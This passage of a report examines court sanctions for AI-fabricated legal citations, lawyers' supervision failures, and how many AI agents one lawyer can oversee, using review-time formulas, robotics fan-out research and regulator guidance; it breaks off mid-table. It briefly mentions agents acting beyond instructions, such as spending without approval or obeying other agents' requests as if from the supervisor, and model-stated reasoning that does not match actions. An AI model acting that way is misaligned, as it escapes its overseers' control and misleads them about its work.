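Lawyers account for about two-fifths of the American entries. Vaquill AI's tally from 12 October 2026 lists 587 cases involving lawyers and 885 involving people who represented themselves. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The database marks 116 of the 587 as having led to a professional sanction. It lists a sum of money for 158, so as far as it shows, most of the lawyers paid nothing. The median sum is $3,000, and the largest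 is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These sums include both fines and opponents' legal fees.

It is less clear whether courts are becoming stricter. Langham, writing for Maryland's bar association in July 2026, saw "less patience, fewer warnings" in the same database. But the figures in Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, point the other way:

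| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| Involving people representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The mix of lawyers and self-represented people barely changed, so it does not explain the fall. Delay in imposing sanctions probably explains part of it. Of the 20 cases involving lawyers in the sample from late May, five had only reached an order to show cause, in which a judge demands an explanation before deciding on a penalty. Some of the 2026 cases will therefore end in sanctions that came too late for the July figures.

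Outcomes also vary widely from judge to judge. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeals court that merely reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of bad citations and wanted sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the judge ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in opponents' fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem.

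### Which lawyers get caught

Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn conducted the most careful study of the lawyers in the database, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025). Pfefferkorn downloaded the American entries on 9 October 2025, kept those involving lawyers or paralegals, and removed one duplicate and two misclassified cases. The remaining 114 cases had orders dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. Pfefferkorn used the orders to identify which side and which firm had filed the false material, filled gaps from court records, and took each firm's size from its website or a directory. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the sample contains 129 firms and government offices.

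Half of the 129 were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including a family lawyer who had four cases in 30 days. The orders identified the AI tool in only 34 cases, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT.

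Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so they would fill much of the sample even if every firm made errors equally often. The sample therefore does not show that small firms are nine times as likely to file false citations. Comparing risk would require the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size, which nobody has. Small firms may also face opponents with more time to look up their citations. Pfefferkorn's suggestion that overworked lawyers with little support are more exposed is plausible, but it cannot be tested with these data.

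The figures on tools have a similar weakness. By October 2026, Vaquill AI could find a named tool in only 117 of the 587 cases involving American lawyers. About half of those 117 involved ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 involved products sold specifically to lawyers, so banning ChatGPT would leave part of the problem in place. The number of cases per tool does not show which is safest, because it depends heavily on how many lawyers use each one.

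### Drafters and signers

Judges' orders are more informative than the totals because they often set out who did what to a document before it reached the court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case with the invented *Varghese* decision, the lawyer Steven Schwartz wrote the brief, using ChatGPT to research an area of federal law he did not know. Peter LoDuca, a lawyer who had worked with him for more than 25 years, signed it because Schwartz was not allowed to appear in that court. The judge, Castel (2023), found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that LoDuca had read the brief for "flow" and grammar and looked up none of the cases.

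Both lawyers had warnings. Schwartz ran one of the right checks when he searched for the full *Varghese* decision. He admitted he couldn't find it, but he relied on it before the court anyway because he assumed ChatGPT had access to something other sources lacked. He said, "I just never thought it could be made up." When the airline's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it.

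In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Rudwin Ayala, of the large injury firm Morgan & Morgan, drafted requests to exclude evidence from a trial in Wyoming. He uploaded the draft to the firm's own AI platform and asked it to "add more case law". The filing cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. It carried the electronic signatures of Ayala, his supervisor T. Michael Morgan, and the local counsel, Taly Goody (local counsel are locally licensed lawyers who sponsor colleagues from other states). Neither Morgan nor Goody had received a copy before filing.

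Both had relied on Ayala's experience. In the US District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), Judge Kelly Rankin called Morgan's reliance understandable but held that making no inquiry at all could not be reasonable. Some inquiry might have made it a closer question. The judge also noted that the fake citations looked odd because they lacked page numbers for the passages they relied on and the full dates that Westlaw and Lexis add automatically. A signer who had glanced at them would have had a reason to look further. Morgan was fined only $1,000, but AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in another case because of the Wyoming case.

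In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's suit in Alabama, the usual roles were reversed because the supervisor added the false citations. The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) describes how lawyers at the firm Butler Snow prepared two motions. William Cranford wrote the first drafts. Matthew Reeves, a partner who supervised him, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the judge that he did not normally check citations his supervisors added.

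William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He skimmed the second and approved it within about 15 minutes, focusing on the facts and headings because Reeves had already reviewed it. Lunsford said that in more than a decade he had never known Reeves to add a citation without checking it. But the two partners usually took their additions from earlier briefs. Reeves had earned his colleagues' trust while working that way, and they did not know he had changed his method.

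Butler Snow later paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to examine the group's work in the Alabama federal courts and the appeals court above them. A team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. Judge Anna Manasco took this into account when she decided not to suspend the three lawyers from practising in her court, but she still publicly reprimanded them and removed them from the case. A group with an excellent record can still file five false citations in a week when nobody opens the sources.

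### Work passed between firms

When a document moves between firms, the lawyers who receive it may not know how it was produced. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to K&L Gates. Lawyers there used it in a brief without knowing where the citations had come from, and nobody at either firm checked them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the dispute, found the brief persuasive enough to look up the cases, and could not find some of them. He sanctioned both firms in May 2025.

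The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) dealt with a longer chain of lawyers. A new lawyer in New York used AI to prepare a memorandum. The senior lawyer in that office passed it on without reading the cases, and a local lawyer in Pennsylvania signed and filed it at her request. The judge's staff found the fake cases. The senior lawyer then fired the new one, who had used AI in at least two other cases. The judge objected that the senior lawyer had not explained why she failed to read the cases or why she had not treated the mistake as a lesson. Firing the new lawyer removed one source of errors, but the office could still have passed on the next draft unread.

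In both cases the recipients saw polished text and could not tell how thoroughly it had been checked. If the draft had come with a list of the citations someone had opened, they would have known what was left to check.

### Firms with policies and training

Some of these firms had rules that should have prevented the error. In June 2023, the month of the *Mata* sanctions, Butler Snow warned all its lawyers by email that AI output can look well researched but be wrong. Lawyers needed written permission from a practice group leader to use AI for research and had to check the results by traditional methods. Reeves knew the policy but ignored it, and Lunsford, who would have received any request for permission, never received one.

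The policy controlled who could use an AI tool, but a brief could be filed without anyone checking that the policy had been followed. Cranford did not know that AI was involved, so a rule about AI gave him no reason to look up the citations. After the incident, Butler Snow said it would require lawyers to confirm before filing that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. That rule would have applied to Cranford wherever the citations came from. The firm also conceded that it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what they sign, even if a senior colleague sent it.

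Training and policies have failed to prevent AI errors at other firms too. Morgan & Morgan had trained its staff not to use its AI platform as Ayala did. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, also had policies and training, but AEI reports that in April 2026 one of the firm's partners had to write to the chief bankruptcy judge in Manhattan to express deep "regret that this has occurred". Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still filed nonexistent quotations, although the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When the error came to light, he deleted the quotation marks but kept the incorrect description of the rulings. The judge fined him $2,500 and did not sanction the firm.

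These examples prove that policies and training are not sufficient, but such measures may still help. A firm whose policy stops a false citation before filing never appears in the record. Measuring the benefit would require comparing error rates in similar firms with and without a policy.

### False citations on both sides

Opposing counsel is an unreliable last check on false citations, despite having good reason to expose them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides cited invented cases, with six such citations across three documents. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026), all four lawyers first learned of the fakes, including their own, when Judge Sharion Aycock demanded an explanation.

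Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the documents and a local counsel who signed them without checking. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, practised alone, had no AI policy and had been drafting with an AI program for about six months. Her local counsel discussed the substance of the drafts with her but did not look at the citations. Kathryn Williams, for the city, was a partner in a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify AI output. The judge found that she had ignored the policy and used research software she knew did not cover Mississippi law. Her local counsel had let her add his signature to earlier filings he had not read, and she added it to these as well.

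Williams argued that her legal points were correct even though the cases were fake. Judge Aycock gave her no credit for this, adopting the view in *Johnson v. Dunn* that being right in such circumstances is "pure luck". The clients also suffered, because the court cancelled their March 2026 trial and gave both sides 60 days to find new lawyers. Wilson had cited more invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case two months after apologising in Mississippi.

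The courts in these cases divided the penalties in different ways:

| Case | Lawyer who used AI | Other lawyers involved | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | $5,000, shared with the signer and the firm | Same shared fine | Same shared fine |
| *Wadsworth* (2025) | $3,000 and removal from the case | $1,000 each | None |
| *Lacey* (2025) | None | None | About $31,100, shared by two firms |
| *Johnson* (2025) | Public reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the bar | Same for two; none for two whose names appeared on motions they had not worked on | None |
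| *Withers* (2026) | $2,500 and $3,500; two-year ban from the court; referral to the bar | $1,000 each, removal from the case, referral to the bar | None |

### What the record leaves out

The number of recorded cases, R, is the product of four quantities:

R = N × e × d × w

The number of cases in Charlotin's database, R, is the product of four quantities: the number of AI-assisted filings (N), the share of filings that contain false material (e), the share of those that somebody notices (d), and the share of noticed cases that a judge writes about (w). The database supplies only R. Suppose R doubles in a year while d and w stay the same. If lawyers made four times as many AI-assisted filings, e halved. If they made the same number as before, e doubled. The database's growth therefore doesn't show whether AI-assisted work is becoming safer or more dangerous.

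Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a proposal by Oliver Roberts that would require courts to report AI-related sanctions to the office that administers the federal courts. This would give a fuller count of sanctions, but it would not show how many AI-assisted filings lawyers make or how many errors nobody notices. In *Withers*, two sets of lawyers had a strong incentive to find each other's fakes but missed them all, which suggests that many errors in less closely read filings go unnoticed.

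The record also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. Of the 50 newest entries in late May 2026, 47 involved something invented or a false quotation. Just one involved only a misdescription of a real case, although the tests of legal research tools described earlier found many such errors. Omissions rarely appear, since a judge cannot look up a document that an agent failed to mention. Client letters, contracts and internal notes, which make up most of the 400 daily items in the running example, are also largely absent.

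Few known cases involve more than one or two AI tools, which is the largest gap in the record for someone running many agents. In *Mata*, *Wadsworth* and *Johnson*, a lawyer typed requests into a single program and copied the results. There are only hints of what happens at scale. Wilson and the new lawyer in New York each carried the same habit into several cases. In May 2026, the court in an Oklahoma family case included among its sanctions an audit of the firm's knowledge base, its store of reusable material. A false authority in such a store could enter every brief that draws on it, and agents would draw on it much faster than people do.

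The sanctions record supports only lessons that do not depend on knowing how common errors are. In each of the orders described here, somebody could have exposed the invented cases by looking them up in a legal database, provided that they believed the result. This holds whether one filing in ten contains a fake or one in ten thousand. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. Checking citations would not have exposed that testimony, because factual claims have to be compared with the case file.

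Adding people does not add a check unless one of them is assigned to open the sources. Three lawyers handled the text in *Johnson*, and the two who had not used ChatGPT each assumed that Reeves had opened them. A lawyer who has one agent draft and another polish, then skims the result, could likewise leave the sources unchecked.

A good average does not excuse a bad filing either. In the New York case *LeTennier*, a lawyer pointed out that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the hallucinated ones, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*. Many of the fake citations came after the lawyer knew of the problem, which made matters worse. The supervisor in the running example has a better figure, with 95% of items sound, but a judge who receives one of the other 20 will ask what the lawyer did to check that document.

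## Deciding what to delegate and how many agents to run

Most of the lawyers in the sanctions cases could have checked their one or two documents in an afternoon. A supervisor with 40 agents can run out of time before reading anything closely. That supervisor has to decide before the agents start which tasks to hand over, what the agents may do without asking, and how much output one person can review.

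### Sorting the tasks

National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal software company Filevine, proposes sorting tasks into green, yellow and red. Agents may work alone on green tasks, such as routing enquiries, organising documents and basic scheduling. On yellow tasks, such as research memos and medical chronologies, the agent writes a draft and a lawyer checks each claim against its linked source. Red tasks, such as final settlement negotiations and decisions that could end a case, stay with people.

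This scheme is easy to remember, but it sorts tasks by type of work, which is a poor guide to risk. Scheduling is green, yet an agent that enters a filing deadline a week late can lose the client's case. Supervisors would be safer asking how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily they could spot it.

| Task | Harm from an error | Reversible? | Ease of checking | Sensible arrangement |
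|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming and sorting documents | Usually small | Yes, if the firm keeps the originals | Easy | Agent works alone, with occasional checks |
| Entering a court deadline | Can end the case | Only until the date passes | Easy | Agent proposes, a person confirms every date |
| Chronology from medical records | Moderate to serious | Yes, until someone relies on it | Easy for entries, hard for omissions | Lawyer checks entries and looks separately for gaps |
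| Settlement offer to an opponent | Can bind the client | Rarely, once sent | Easy to read, but needs judgment | Agent drafts, lawyer decides and sends |

Ease of checking also determines whether delegating saves any time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that agents do best at programming because a computer can test the output and errors surface quickly. It names law among the fields where agents struggle most, because only a qualified person can verify the work. If a lawyer needs half an hour to write a note and half an hour to check an agent's version, delegating it saves no time.

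### Writing the instructions

Instructions should state the goal, the sources the agent may use, what the finished item must contain and when to stop. They can also make review quicker, for example by requiring the agent to put a link and the relevant passage next to every citation. Since every agent will follow the same instructions, a supervisor should test them on one agent and read all of its output before giving them to the rest.

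Instructions also go out of date. In a fictional case study from the SRA's guidance on supervision, six paralegals at a property firm advised clients using a detailed template for one developer's leases. The developer changed its standard terms, but nobody updated the template, and the paralegals did not know they had to read the leases too. Their supervising partner checked none of the outgoing advice. The error lasted more than five years, and the disciplinary tribunal fined the firm £15,000.

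The team was small and the error had a shared cause, so giving the partner fewer people to supervise would not have helped. Comparing one letter with its lease would have exposed it. For agents, the equivalent is to make a named person responsible for each instruction file and have that person retest it whenever the law, the source documents or the underlying model changes.

### Limiting what agents may do

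The National Law Review article compares an agent to a building foreman told to pour a foundation by Friday. The concrete truck cannot come until Monday, so the foreman hires a new crew at a 50% premium without asking. The instruction was clear, but nobody had set a spending limit.

A technical limit is more reliable than a written one. An agent that drafts letters in one client's case needs to read that client's file, but it does not need the firm's email account, e-filing password or payment card. Without them, it cannot send, file or buy anything by mistake. The same article recommends that no agent email a client, an opponent or a court until a person clicks to release the message. Human approval matters most for irreversible actions because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the usual remedy of rolling a system back to an earlier state may be impossible.

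Permissions can also spread when an agent launches sub-agents and passes tasks to them, because a sub-agent may treat another agent's request as if it came from the supervisor. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each sub-agent only the permissions its task requires and checking its authority again at every sensitive action. They also suggest a cap on the number of sub-agents, a time limit after which each one shuts down, and a stop command that reaches all of them.

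### Deciding what agents must refer to the supervisor

Agents need written rules on when to stop and ask. In legal work these would cover documents that contradict each other, a fact missing from the file, any message from a court, and any step outside the agent's instructions. But every question takes the supervisor's attention, and an agent can often find the answer itself.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled this choice for several agents that share one person. Each agent can search the records for missing information, carry on with other parts of its task, or put a question in the queue. Every failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records at all. If the chance that the answer is there is *p*, and one search finds an existing answer with probability *a*, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

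p × a × (1 − a)ᵏ / (1 − p + p × (1 − a)ᵏ)

Suppose that *p* is 60% and *a* is 50%. The first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21%, the third 14% and the fourth 8%. After two or three failures it usually makes sense to ask.

In the model, an agent with other work to do can also be better off asking early, since the supervisor may answer while it carries on. It can withdraw the question if a later search succeeds. The order in which the supervisor should answer depends on all the waiting questions together, so no method that scores each agent separately is always best. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the researchers' method had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for deciding when to ask. The researchers assumed every answer and every successful search was correct. A lawyer cannot assume that, because an agent may find the wrong document and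 stop looking.

### Keeping a record

For each item, the record should show which version of the instruction and model the agent used, which documents it opened, what it searched for, who reviewed the result, how long the review took and what the reviewer changed. Vendors also sell logs of an agent's "reasoning", the text in which a model sets out its steps. These logs are useful but weaker evidence because, as Reid and colleagues note, a model's stated reasoning does not always match what it then does. A list of opened files is less likely to be wrong because it comes from the software around the model.

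A record of review times and corrections helps a firm justify its supervision arrangements to a regulator and decide how many agents to run.

### Calculating a limit from review time

The calculation starts with the time the supervisor has for review. Each item takes some minutes to review, and a certain share of items also need repair. Multiplying the average time per item by the number of items each agent produces gives the supervisor's time per agent. Dividing the available time by that figure gives the limit:

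agents = supervisor minutes / (items per agent × (review minutes + share flawed × repair minutes))

In the running example, each agent produces 10 items a day, a review takes 6 minutes and 5% of items are flawed. Suppose the supervisor can spend six hours (360 minutes) a day reviewing and fixing items, and that fixing a flawed item takes 20 minutes. The average item then takes 6 + 0.05 × 20 = 7 minutes, so each agent requires 70 minutes a day. Since 360 / 70 = 5.1, the supervisor can handle at most five agents. The earlier estimate of eight assumed an eight-hour day with no other duties and no repairs.

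Running 40 agents is impossible on these figures even if reading takes no time. The agents would produce 400 items a day, about 20 of them flawed, and repairing those would take 400 minutes.

| Change to the example | Supervisor minutes per agent | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 5 agents |
| No item is flawed | 60 | 6 agents |
| A quarter of items are flawed | 110 | 3 agents |
| Review takes 3 minutes instead of 6 | 40 | 9 agents |
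| Supervisor has 3 hours instead of 6 | 70 | 2 agents |

Making review quicker raises the limit much more than making the agents perfect. Links to sources and a standard layout can shorten review without making it worse. Skimming also raises the limit, because the formula has no term for errors the reviewer misses. The formula gives the largest workload that fits into the day, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of the review. Running fewer agents still helps. Five agents produce 50 items a day, so at the same 10% miss rate, the daily chance of missing at least one error falls from 87% to 22%.

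The figures are different for long documents. In the Vals AI test described earlier, the leading model failed at least one requirement in about 73% of tasks. If each agent writes one such document a day, and the lawyer needs 60 minutes to review it and another 40 to correct it if it is flawed, the lawyer spends an average of 89 minutes per document and can supervise at most four agents.

Sorting tasks by risk changes the result less than one might expect. Suppose that four of an agent's ten items are low-risk and need no individual review, four take the usual 6 minutes, and two are high-risk and need 12 minutes each. Review then takes 48 minutes and repairs take 6, so one person can supervise six agents. Half of the time saved on the low-risk items goes to the high-risk ones.

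A supervisor who exceeds the limit builds up a backlog. At 7 minutes per item, a supervisor with 360 minutes a day can review about 51 items. Ten agents would produce 100 a day, leaving about 240 unread by the end of a five-day week. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when work exceeds it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

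### Lessons from people who control several robots

Robotics researchers met the same problem two decades ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and on the effort of dealing with it, which for simplicity can be measured as time:

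fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

The review-time formula is another form of the same calculation. An agent that produces ten items in 360 minutes finishes one every 36 minutes. The supervisor spends 7 of those minutes reviewing the item and can ignore the agent for the other 29, so fan-out is 36 / 7, or about 5.1.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots that searched a field of obstacles for ten targets. Earlier paid volunteers had not tried very hard, so the researchers had people race in groups of eight for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, and fan-out was the average number in motion. Simple robots stopped at any obstacle, bouncing robots tried to get around it, and planning robots worked out a path.

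| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bouncing | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Planning | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

With 18 robots available, people kept between one and nine busy. The number depended on the robot, the difficulty of the task and the size of the display, so a lawyer who manages nine agents on routine letters may manage only three on appeals. The experiments are weaker evidence about the quality of supervision, because the simulated robots never crashed and the measure counted only how many were moving.

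Olsen and Wood also found that interaction time varied. People seemed to need more of it when they ran more robots, because they had to choose which robot to help and remember what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich thought this recall was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. A lawyer who moves between five clients' cases has the same difficulty. The 6 minutes in the example should therefore include the time needed to remember the case. That time should be shorter if one supervisor's agents all work on related matters.

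The original formula also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people supervising simulated military drones. A drone might wait because the operator was busy with another one or had not noticed that it needed help. Adding the waiting time gives

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

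If each item in the running example waits 5 minutes, fan-out falls to 29 / 12 + 1, or 3.4. In the drone simulations, accounting for waiting time reduced predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. The reduction was still 36% in a highly automated system where operators stepped in only for exceptions.

These percentages do not apply directly to legal work, because a drone may miss its target while it waits, whereas a draft contract can usually wait a few hours without harm. The drone results are a better guide to agents that answer clients, negotiate or work towards a deadline that day. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy percent of an eight-hour day is 336 minutes, and using this figure instead of 360 lowers the limit in the example from five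 agents to four.

### When output outgrows review

Software companies show what can happen when nobody limits rising output to what people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

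The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests. They compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Average output rose by more than that, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but the rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, and the researchers could not separate its causes.

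The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Automated tools took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

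The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers who were given more pull requests approved most of the extra ones without comment.

Even with thinner review, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes were no more common after AI-written changes. But as He and colleagues acknowledge, these measures miss defects that nobody has found yet, and the figures on review describe a trend at one company without proving its cause. Lawyers also have less protection than programmers, who can run automated tests and reverse a bad change the same day. A lawyer who has filed a false citation can only withdraw it and explain.

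Other developers report similar pressure. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents said AI had increased the number of pull requests. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) includes interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads, and links those loads to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. It also quotes one company's instruction to its agents that people must not review the code. A law firm that followed that instruction for court filings would breach the signing duty.

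### How the English regulator judges span

The SRA's June 2026 guidance, revised after *Mazur*, sets no maximum number of people per supervisor. Firms must consider how much harm defective work could do, how much judgment the work needs, how experienced the staff are, and how much time the supervisor has after other duties. The SRA warns that when one person supervises too many people, supervision can become infrequent or amount to little more than following a process.

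In one of the SRA's examples, a solicitor with their own caseload supervises ten paralegals who do high-volume work, and looks at that work only every few months. The SRA would not consider this effective supervision. The example also appeared in the SRA's previous guidance, so it was not a response to *Mazur*.

In case study 2, which is fictional, 12 paralegals at a consumer claims firm followed a process map. Some took account of new information from the other side, while others followed the steps regardless and sent identical letters. Their supervisor worked three days a week, had other duties, and had a background in criminal cases. He or she discussed casework only when someone asked. After the regulator investigated, the firm hired three more full-time lawyers to supervise and had supervisors check randomly chosen files from each paralegal every month. The disciplinary tribunal still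 fined the firm £30,000.

In both examples, the supervisor saw very little of the work, and in case study 2 the supervisor also lacked the right experience. The examples therefore do not show that ten or 12 people are too many to supervise. The SRA accepts an arrangement in which one solicitor oversees three legal executives, who manage five paralegals on standardised, low-value injury claims. That solicitor controls the templates, meets the legal executives weekly, reviews data on the caseload and personally decides whether each medical expert's report is adequate.

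The guidance is stricter for firms that do high-risk work in large volumes. One firm in the examples checked only a small sample of its files, arguing that it had too many for a supervisor to see each one. The SRA rejected this and said that a firm with that business model should pay for enough supervision. The same answer would apply to a lawyer who starts 40 agents on asylum appeals and then claims to have had no time to supervise them. The guidance also calls for "appropriate human review" of AI-assisted work, but it does not specify how much AI output one person can supervise.

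### Mass-produced letters and lawsuits in the United States

American courts were dealing with lawyers who put their names on huge volumes of work long before generative AI. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids consumer debt collectors from falsely implying that a letter comes from a lawyer. Courts have interpreted this to mean that a lawyer whose name is on a letter or lawsuit must have been meaningfully involved in it.

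In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), Philip Jackson, a part-time lawyer for a collection agency, let the agency print his signature on about a million letters a year. He had approved the standard letters and the general procedure but had never looked at the file of Christ Clomon, who was sent one of the letters over a $9.42 debt. A federal appeals court held that the letters were misleading and upheld an award of $1,000. Reviewing a million files a year at 6 minutes each would take 100,000 hours, the work of about 50 full-time lawyers.

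The rule depends on what the letter implies. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), the same court accepted a law firm's letter that clearly stated that no lawyer had personally reviewed the account. Such a disclaimer would help little on a court filing because of the signing duty.

In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014), a judge held that a New Jersey law firm falsely implied meaningful involvement by a lawyer when it filed a complaint against Daniel Bock. Software and staff had prepared the complaint, and the firm's records showed that a lawyer had spent about four seconds on it, on a day when he reviewed 673 complaints. The judge's standard, based on Rule 11 and its state equivalent, requires the lawyer to draft or carefully review the complaint and make a reasonable inquiry into the claim.

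In 2016 an appeals court set the ruling aside without deciding whether it was right, because the judge first had to consider whether Bock had suffered the kind of concrete harm that a federal lawsuit requires. In 2017 the judge found that he had, and again ruled in his favour. Meanwhile, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had reached a settlement in which the firm and two of its partners agreed to pay $1 million. The bureau said that the firm's lawyers had sometimes spent less than 30 seconds on a case before suing.

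Lawyers can meet the requirement of meaningful involvement in collection letters by designing a good process. In 2018 a federal judge in Ohio rejected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's case against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, a firm that sent collection letters on its letterhead without a lawyer reviewing each account. The judge found that the firm's lawyers were meaningfully involved because they had helped to set up the system, including the letters and the checks on incoming accounts. But those letters carried no individual lawyer's signature.

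This law protects consumers from a false impression, so it does not govern research notes or letters between companies. It is still useful for judging how people supervise agents. A lawyer who writes an instruction file and never reads what the agents produce is much like Jackson. One who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day is closer to the lawyer in *Bock*. Someone who reviews 400 items in 360 minutes has 54 seconds for each, which might be enough to check a scheduling email but is not enough to review a lawsuit.

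### Would a fixed ratio be better?

Neither the SRA nor the American Model Rules set a maximum number of workers per supervisor. A fixed ratio, such as five agents to one lawyer, would be easier to follow and enforce. A junior lawyer could refuse a sixth agent, and a regulator could act before an error reached a client. Some professions already have such ratios. California, for example, requires hospitals to have at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards.

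Agents are a poor unit for such a rule. One agent may produce ten items a day and another a thousand, and either may launch sub-agents. A firm with 40 agents could comply by merging them into five larger ones without reducing the work. The ratio would also give renaming files the same weight as calculating court deadlines.

A case-by-case standard avoids these problems but gives firms little help in advance. A supervisor who looks at ten paralegals' work every few months clearly violates it, but it is much less clear whether a lawyer who spends three minutes on every item from nine agents does. In 2019 the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to be more specific by proposing a rule that described what review by a lawyer would be enough before a lawsuit over a debt, but it left that part out of the final version.

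A limit on the volume of work would be better than either. Each firm would record how many minutes its supervisors have for review and how long each type of item takes, calculate a daily maximum from these, and pause its agents when they reach that maximum. This is close to the maximum review load that Reid and colleagues propose for each reviewer and level of risk. A firm might cheat by allowing two minutes for an item that needs ten, but a regulator could compare the figure with the firm's logs and those of similar firms. For a few high-risk tasks, such as starting a lawsuit, the regulator could also publish a minimum review time and require firms to justify going below it. Staying within the limit should count in a firm's favour but not be conclusive, since a lawyer can keep a document open for six minutes and barely read it.

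## Checking every citation before a filing is signed

A daily limit on volume works only if the supervisor knows how thoroughly to review each item. Somebody has to check every citation in a court filing. The signing duty covers the whole filing, so a lawyer cannot vouch for only 29 of its 30 citations.

A single false citation can be enough for a sanction. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* reports more than 24 fake citations. But according to Exterro, a legal software company, the court considered even one fake case sanctionable and held that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

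Suppose that a brief has 30 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If the lawyer checks 15 citations at random and misses one in ten of the false ones among them, as in the running example, the chance that a false citation remains in the brief is about 28%. Checking all 30 cuts it to about 6%. The agent would need an error rate of 0.2% per citation, a tenth of the assumed rate, to do as well with no checking.

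### Six checks

Each check needs its own source, and each lets some errors through.

| Check | Source to use | Error it catches | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
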